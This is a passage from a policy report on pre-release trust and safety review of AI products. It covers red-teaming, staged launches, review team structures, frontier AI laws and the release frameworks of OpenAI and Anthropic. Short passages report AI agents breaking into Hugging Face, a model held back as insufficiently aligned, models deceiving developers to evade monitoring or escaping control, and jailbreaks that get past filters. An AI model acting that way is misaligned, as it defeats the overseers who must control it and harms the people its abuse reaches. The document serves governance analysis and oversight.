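Domain experts should do some of the red-teaming. Vykhrest also wants them on internal teams throughout development, for instance child development specialists on a product for minors. An expert who joins shortly before launch may find a serious flaw in the basic design too late for the team to do more than adjust a filter.

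Thorn recommends red-teaming throughout development and using the results in further training, so that requests that produced abusive material are less likely to do so again. Thorn distinguishes red-teaming from a safety assessment, in which testers check a model against criteria set in advance. A red team can find abuses that nobody had listed, but its results depend on who is on the team and how long they try. A safety assessment is narrower and easier to repeat on the next version, so it is more useful for setting the conditions a model must meet to pass a gate.

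A tester who tries to generate child abuse images may break the law, so Thorn advises companies to consult lawyers and suggests two indirect methods. Testers can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic images of children. If it does both, it may be able to combine them. Engineers can also send the model's output directly to a classifier, which returns a score without anyone rendering the image. Neither method is fully reliable, since a model that produces both kinds of content may not combine them, and a classifier will miss some images.

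After these tests, the company can open the product to a small group. Thorn recommends several such launches, with users who represent the eventual public where possible. Customers who volunteer for early access may be more skilled and better behaved than later users.

The reporting channel should be ready before this first group arrives. Thorn recommends letting people report a problem from inside the product as soon as they see it, linking them to support services and giving the trust and safety team written procedures for handling reports. For a photo editor, the company would also need a reporting form that works without an account, because the person in an edited picture may not be a customer.

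A limited release also helps a company estimate how many reviewers it will need. If 10,000 users send 40 reports a day, a million users reporting at the same rate would send 4,000. A company with enough reviewers for only 500 reports a day should hire more, release more slowly or narrow the feature. Longer shifts are a poor solution because, as Thorn warns, exposure to abuse material can cause lasting trauma. The eSafety Commissioner also includes the health of employees and moderators in its safety reviews.

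### General release and later changes

Once anyone can use the product, the company needs to monitor both what users ask for and what the model produces. Thorn wants companies to correct the model's safeguards as well as act against the user. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the photo editor's filter, suspending that person does little to stop others from using it. Staff can add a rule to block the prompt and close variants. Automated detection will sometimes flag innocent users, so Thorn recommends involving people in these decisions and giving users a way to appeal.

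The number of user reports is a poor rollback trigger by itself, because it may rise when the company makes the reporting button easier to find or fall when victims stop expecting an answer. Reviewers should also examine a regular sample of outputs. For the photo editor, one confirmed image of an undressed child could justify suspending all edits to people, while suspected receipt fraud might require a pattern of cases. Someone with authority to act on the triggers in the decision record has to be available at all times, including weekends.

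A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to do nearly all its preventive work before an open release. Monitoring after the release mainly informs warnings and future models.

The guides differ somewhat on what should reopen the review. The Partnership on AI's examples of significant updates are adding a new medium, such as video, and connecting a model to live databases. The UK government mentions further training and access to tools or plugins. Thorn's test is whether an update measurably increases the model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material.

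A trust and safety team could combine these examples and add two more: a younger or otherwise more vulnerable group of users, and any loosening of a safeguard. News of abuse on a competitor's product should also prompt a check, because the same people may try the same method elsewhere. When a change reopens the review, staff can start by repeating the attacks that worked on earlier versions, since further training may have undone an old fix.

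### Central, embedded and mixed teams

These tasks need people who know the product well and people who can disagree with its managers. TSPA describes three levels of maturity in how companies organise this work. At the lowest level, safety staff depend on personal relationships with product teams and on opportunities to help. At the middle level, companies have a regular review process but may still keep safety teams in separate parts of the organisation. At the highest level, every major product has dedicated safety staff, an executive supports the work, and a safety review is compulsory before launch.

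TSPA gives no figures showing that companies at the highest level cause less harm, so the comparison below mostly covers incentives and daily working conditions.

| Structure | Speed | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central review team | Launches queue for the same reviewers, who must learn each product first | Strongest, since the reviewers do not work for the product's manager | Deep knowledge of abuse across products, weaker knowledge of each design |
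| Specialists in product teams | Fastest, because advice is available during daily work | Weakest, since the specialist may share the team's targets and manager | Good knowledge of one product, but one person cannot know every kind of abuse |
| Mixture | Quick for routine questions, slower for risky launches | Depends on who manages the specialists and who signs | Broadest, but the company pays for two groups and has to keep them informed |

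A central team can notice when a fraud ring moves from one product to another. However, it may not hear about the photo editor until the engineers think they have finished, when each objection means rework. If the company launches many products in the same month, the team will have to rush some reviews or delay some launches.

A specialist who sits with the engineers can suggest a safer design in an afternoon. After a year, though, the specialist may find it awkward to oppose a launch that colleagues' bonuses depend on. They may also have nobody nearby who understands an unfamiliar form of abuse well enough to check their judgement.

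A mixture of embedded specialists and a central team is probably the best arrangement for a large company. The specialists would do most of the work up to internal deployment, while the central team would maintain the shared policy, supply experts on particular types of abuse, and sign off on risky launches. The specialists should report to the head of trust and safety, who would decide their pay and promotion.

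When a specialist and central reviewers share the work, each may rely on the other to test the filter in every language. The three lines model has the same weakness. Each task in the table of stages therefore needs one named person responsible for it. In a start-up with one trust and safety employee, these distinctions between roles hardly apply, and an outside reviewer may be the only practical source of independence.

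### Whether early review slows harmless work

Most new features will not hurt anyone, so a full review of each would waste time. It could also make people less safe, because tired reviewers would give less attention to the dangerous cases and product teams would learn to avoid review. TSPA acknowledges that it can be hard to make the case for safety in young companies that are trying to grow.

In *New tools for tech companies to prioritise safety*, Australia's eSafety Commissioner says an hour spent understanding online harms could save a start-up months or years of lost revenue, reputation and trust. This reply is close to Vykhrest's argument about the cost of adding safety late. Even if the regulator is right about a feature that would have caused a scandal, that does not show the hour is worthwhile for the many features that would have been harmless anyway.

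Matching the review to the risk is a better approach. The Partnership on AI does this by setting different guidance for different classes of model. For a narrow model such as a music generator, it asks for a review team from several disciplines only when sensitive uses are involved, such as those that could injure someone. If the developer publishes such a model openly, the Partnership recommends light monitoring of user feedback but does not include it in its minimum practices. The UK government similarly does not expect companies with lower-risk systems to consider all the measures it lists for frontier developers. Thorn lets companies choose whether to repeat red-teaming with every minor feature or only with major ones.

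In practice, a product team could answer five questions when it proposes a change:

- Can the system now act outside the conversation, for example by sending a message?
- Can it produce realistic images, video or voices of people?
- Will children or another vulnerable group gain access?
- Does the change weaken or remove a safeguard?
- Has a similar feature elsewhere led to serious abuse?

If every answer is no, the team could record the answers and continue. If one answer is yes, the team would bring in a specialist, and several yes answers could require the full sequence of tasks. A new font would pass in minutes, while the photo editor would need the full sequence because of the yes answers to the second and fifth questions alone.

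The people who want to launch would answer the questions, and they may honestly fail to see a risk or may divide a large change into several small ones. Trust and safety staff should therefore check a random sample of the changes that passed without review, look at each product's small changes together every few months, and be able to require a review of any change. A team found to have wrongly answered no would face a full review of its next few changes. Some harmful features would still get through, but staff would have more time to examine those they already had reason to worry about.

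## What laws and government agreements require before release

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary, but two groups of laws make some of them compulsory for some companies. Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. Online-safety laws are meant to protect people from illegal content and children from harmful content, and trust and safety teams have worked under them for several years. None of the laws in the table requires a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a chatbot. They mostly require companies to produce documents, and they differ in who sees the documents and when.

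| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has duties | What must exist before or at release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework (larger developers) and transparency report | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from larger developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
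| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California | As in New York | As in New York |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force | Providers of these models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation and, for the largest models, risk assessment and safeguards | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
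| EU Digital Services Act | In force | For the duty described here, designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessment before a function likely to have a critical impact | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Mainly services on which users share content, and search services | Risk assessment before a significant change | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

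### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

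SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

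The framework required by SB 53 must describe the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how it reviews them when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company has to comply with its own framework, which makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. But SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change a few weeks later.

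Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report includes the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Because developers can publish the report at launch, outsiders may have no time to question it before the model is released.

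Use by the company's own staff does not trigger a transparency report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does so every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

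Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which apply to large developers. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists.

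If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that employees can bring these cases themselves and recover lawyers' fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the reporting employee monthly updates and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses.

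These protections may not cover much of a trust and safety team. Someone who tests whether a model helps with bioweapons is probably covered, but a colleague who investigates romance fraud probably isn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects that colleague for reporting a breach of SB 53, but a warning that a new feature will help fraudsters usually wouldn't count as reporting one.

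New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly and quarterly updates. California's SB 53 already requires the same, although the law firm presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, in a bill published by the New York State Senate, drops this ban and copies most of SB 53. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York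 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York is stricter than California on some procedures. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, and the state must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not include test results.

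Illinois also requires an independent audit under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law requires disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and frameworks and annual audits from a year later. A company that later qualifies as large has 90 days before its first audit duty begins. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

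The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complied with the framework requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. A developer can release several models between audits, so this audit, like the internal audits discussed earlier, is better suited to checking the release process than to judging any one launch.

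California has since passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one as a condition of release. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. A company might still want an audit because a court may consider it in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit does not settle the case.

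From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from auditing an AI system's compliance with state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could still favor a company in the hope of being hired later.

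### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more information around the time of release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk and requires its provider to test it, including with adversarial attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

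The EU AI Act largely leaves open how companies comply. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework, decide in advance what level of each systemic risk is acceptable, and commit not to release a model unless its risks meet that standard. They must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

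Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days. The report resembles a safety case and tells the regulator far more than the summaries California requires. The company still chooses the standard for acceptable risk and decides whether to release the model, but the Commission can later require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

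Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Act in another way.

A 2026 amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

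### Online-safety laws and chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the launch review that trust and safety staff want. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the risks of their services every year, and again before launching a function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment includes illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. The company must then adopt reasonable safeguards.

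Companies keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission or the national regulator on request. They also have an independent audit every year. The public normally sees the risk assessment only after this audit, which may be long after the function has launched.

This duty applies to a chatbot inside a designated social network, such as Grok on X. It applies to a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that chatbot too. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million threshold for designation. Even if a chatbot counts as a search engine, its owner could dispute whether the duty covers functions that have little to do with search, such as image editing.

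The UK's Online Safety Act requires companies, large and small, to assess the risk of illegal content before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation. "Significant" is a lower threshold than "critical". If children are likely to use the service, companies must also assess the risks to them. They must keep a written record of these assessments, which Ofcom, the regulator, can demand.

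Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users, or if it searches several websites or databases. A tool that generates pornography must check users' ages. Ofcom's description leaves a private conversation with a chatbot that does none of these things outside the Act, even if the answers are harmful. The UK government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the law to all chatbot providers.

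### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported in October. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord's four steps include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

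Schuett and others recommend these arrangements, and a board committee could give reviewers someone above the chief executive to appeal to. But the accord is voluntary, as were the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it sets no fines. A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deception of customers, but that would depend on existing consumer law.

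### One release: a chatbot that edits photos

Suppose the photo editor from the previous section belongs to a large American developer, which launches it in California, the EU and the UK in December 2026. The chatbot is a separate app that each user talks to privately. Besides fake nudes and forged receipts, the company worries about users getting help with a biological weapon or humiliating a classmate with a doctored photo.

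Under SB 53, the company must first use the criteria in its own framework to decide whether it is releasing a substantially modified frontier model. If it connected the chatbot to a separate, smaller image model, it may not have to publish a new transparency report. If it does publish one, it must list images among the outputs, but its risk summaries need only cover catastrophic risks. The summaries probably don't have to cover fake nudes, which have one victim each, or forged receipts, because even thousands of them are very unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

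In the EU, the company must consider whether the new function changes its assessment of systemic risk. The code's appendix lists child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images as matters to consider when looking for further risks, but they are not among the four risks that companies must always assess. The new bans address fake nudes more directly. The AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated images in a machine-readable form, with an exception for standard editing. A mark may help someone detect a forged receipt, but it does not prevent the forgery, and it does little for a classmate who has already been ridiculed over a fake image.

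If the same editor were part of a large social network, the company would probably have to assess the fake nude and the doctored photo before launch under both the EU and UK online-safety laws, because users could post the results immediately. In the private app, the UK duty might not apply unless the chatbot also searched the web or let users share their edits, and the EU duty would depend on whether the app had been designated under the EU law. The company's duties can therefore depend more on which product contains the editor than on what the editor can do.

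American federal law mostly deals with fake nudes after someone shares them. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such an image without consent and gives platforms that host users' content 48 hours to remove it after a valid request. The act does not require a company that builds an image editor to test the editor before release. Fraud is also illegal, but none of these laws clearly requires the developer of a private chatbot to assess the risk of ordinary receipt fraud before release. A trust and safety team that wants such a review would have to rely on company policy to get one.

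### Enforcement so far

The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so neither state can enforce them yet. No penalty under California's SB 53 appears to be public. Outsiders can hardly tell whether companies are complying, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the first annual overview of incidents is not due until January 2027.

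Whether a company has complied with SB 53 can depend on how its framework is worded. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber ability could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rule has an advantage in arguing about what the rule means, and a vague rule is harder to enforce.

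The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act only in August 2026. It has enforced the Digital Services Act for longer, and fined X €120 million under that law in December 2025. That decision concerned misleading account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it did not involve the duty to assess a function before launch.

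The Commission is investigating whether X met this duty by assessing Grok's functions before adding them to the network. It opened the investigation in January 2026 after users made sexualised images of real people with Grok. Ofcom opened its own investigation of X that month, which includes whether the company updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Opening these investigations does not establish that X breached its duties. Ofcom had already fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nudes, £50,000 in November 2025, though that fine was for failing to check users' ages.

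The European Commission used the duty to get a programme on the TikTok Lite app withdrawn without first having to prove that it had harmed anyone, though it acted only after the launch. The programme, which TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024, gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily within days, and that August it made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU.

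## What frontier companies say they do

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so the wording of that framework largely determines what California can enforce. Companies also say in their frameworks, system cards and blog posts how they decide on a release, but these documents are much weaker evidence of what happens when a launch date is close. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI had two published frameworks at the time, but neither shows whether the allegation is true.

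Most of these documents concern catastrophic harm. Sexual imagery, self-harm, fraud and harassment mostly fall under usage policies, product reviews and the work of trust and safety staff. A new feature may therefore go through two kinds of review, and companies say far more about the one for catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

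During research, OpenAI staff train and test the model in closed environments without live internet access. The company cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. During internal deployment, employees can let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Containment then offers less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's training, limits on its permissions and live monitoring. External deployment opens the model to people and organisations outside the company.

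OpenAI tightened this system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. IT之家 reports that it also has a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not require each research project to have its own shutdown mechanism, so stopping a workload does not depend on the team running it.

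A review before internal use adds protection, because a company that reviews models only before public release may already have given a dangerous one to thousands of employees. But OpenAI is vague about who carries out the reviews. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, and overseen by a committee of the board. It is therefore unclear which models the panel sees, and at which stage.

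### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the fullest public account of the release decision. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

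A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one also needs them during development. The decision then goes through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Staff | A Capabilities Report for the advisory group |
| Judgement on the threshold | Safety Advisory Group | A finding that the model has or has not crossed it, or a request for deeper tests |
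| Review of safeguards | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | A Safeguards Report, then a recommendation to deploy, test further or strengthen the safeguards |
| Release decision | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Approval or refusal, including acceptance of residual risk |
| Oversight | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | A review, a demand for information or a reversal |

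The first tests are automated, and reaching a preset score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it. The advisory group can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as red-teaming by experts or laboratory studies. It then makes an overall judgement rather than relying on a score alone.

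OpenAI's Safeguards Report, which resembles a safety case, lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, the residual risk and the limits of the information. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

The second and third arguments depend heavily on skills that trust and safety teams already have. The framework's examples of evidence include how quickly staff detect and act on abuse, how long they take to block a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), and how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices. Someone who has worked to keep banned fraudsters off a marketplace would know a lot about detecting such accounts. But the framework does not require the advisory group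 to include a trust and safety lead.

The group has the advisory role described earlier, with no veto. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

The board can reverse a decision, and its committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework does not require leadership to send the committee every recommendation it rejects, so directors may not know which decisions to ask about.

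Any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which OpenAI promises to track and investigate. For major deployments, the company says it will publish the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so readers of a system card may never learn that the group advised against the launch. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company also regularly includes summaries of outside assessments in system cards.

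### How much the framework commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the second version better organised than the first, but objects that it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be, and so "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the published text. Nobody can precisely calculate the chance of an engineered pandemic, but a company can state what share of attacks its filter must stop. OpenAI says it chooses a measure and a required level of performance for each safeguard. Publishing those figures, at least where they would not help attackers much, would answer much of the criticism.

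The rules on scope also leave room for judgement. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It also covers significant changes, such as a major new feature or the release of a model's weights, if they make the existing reports out of date. The company expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. This saves much repeated work, but whoever first decides that the old report still fits also decides, in effect, that there will be no new review. The advisory group settles ambiguous cases only if someone notices the ambiguity and brings the case to it.

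Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use a competitor's unprotected model instead. But OpenAI would judge the first two conditions itself, when it had a commercial reason to find them satisfied.

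It is also unclear who does the work behind the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A reorganisation would not in itself break the framework, which assigns duties to the advisory group and leadership, but it could leave fewer specialists with time to prepare the evidence.

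### A second framework for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its older Preparedness Framework, to meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The new document sets a lower bar for catastrophe, using SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so both definitions are in use.

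The newer document covers the four risks that the EU code requires companies to assess. All except harmful manipulation have tiers of ability from 1 to 3, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. For manipulation, OpenAI argues that monitoring after launch may address influence operations better than testing beforehand. This is plausible because tests of single messages can miss such operations. But by its own account, OpenAI has only an early method for judging the risk of manipulation before release.

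OpenAI's rule on release is plainer than the one in the older framework. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. When the company accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. These conditions are close to the rollback conditions in a good decision record, but OpenAI does not commit to publishing them for each model or naming the person who would act on them.

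OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Releases were frequent enough in 2026 that this exception could apply often.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI publishes the reasons for these changes within 30 days. Lawyers are a natural choice to oversee a compliance document, but they may favour the kind of loose wording that was disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex.

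### A Critical model under the old framework

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered Critical models only briefly. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no such models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If one reached it sooner, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) both reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI designated its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways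 to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No third version of the framework appears to be public.

This does not establish that OpenAI broke its rule, since the same post sets out safeguards for a Critical model and the company may well consider the condition met. But outsiders saw the standard only when they saw the model that had to meet it. A capability threshold is supposed to constrain a company because the company sets the consequences before it knows which product they would delay.

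OpenAI has restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised product at this level, which finds and exploits security flaws. In November it released the product to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend it within weeks to all approved customers in the same programme, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The case for this release depends on the vetting and on keeping intruders out of approved customers' accounts.

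### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier in development, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

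OpenAI's proposed sign-off for a training run is stricter than the one for release. Several senior managers would review the safety case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers who run the training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

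These are good choices. The veto gives the head of safety a power that OpenAI's advisory group lacks over model releases. The performance reviews give the owner of the risk a personal reason to reduce it, as long as a manager who delays a run for safety isn't penalized more for missing the schedule. The automatic pause applies even when everyone is busy, which is often when a formal right to object fails. It would be odd if the head of safety could stop a training run but only advise on the model's public release.

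OpenAI also recommended keeping records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards, and having a way to trace where a company has used the output of a model that turns out to misbehave, for instance to grade another model's answers. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

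In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back from release. It does not appear to have published a completed safety case, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the documents contain an argument or mainly list controls.

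### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the industry's best-known promise to pause. Under the early versions, the company would stop rather than train or deploy a model whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the main decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* reports that high-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. To address the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, the 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate dangers and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

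Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports describe what the company's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work. The roadmap describes the protections Anthropic intends to build. Anthropic treats these as public goals and will report its progress on them, so missing one does not stop a release.

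Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company thought it could not build some of the strongest protections without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the same dangerous models may still be built, and the people who worried about them may have less influence.

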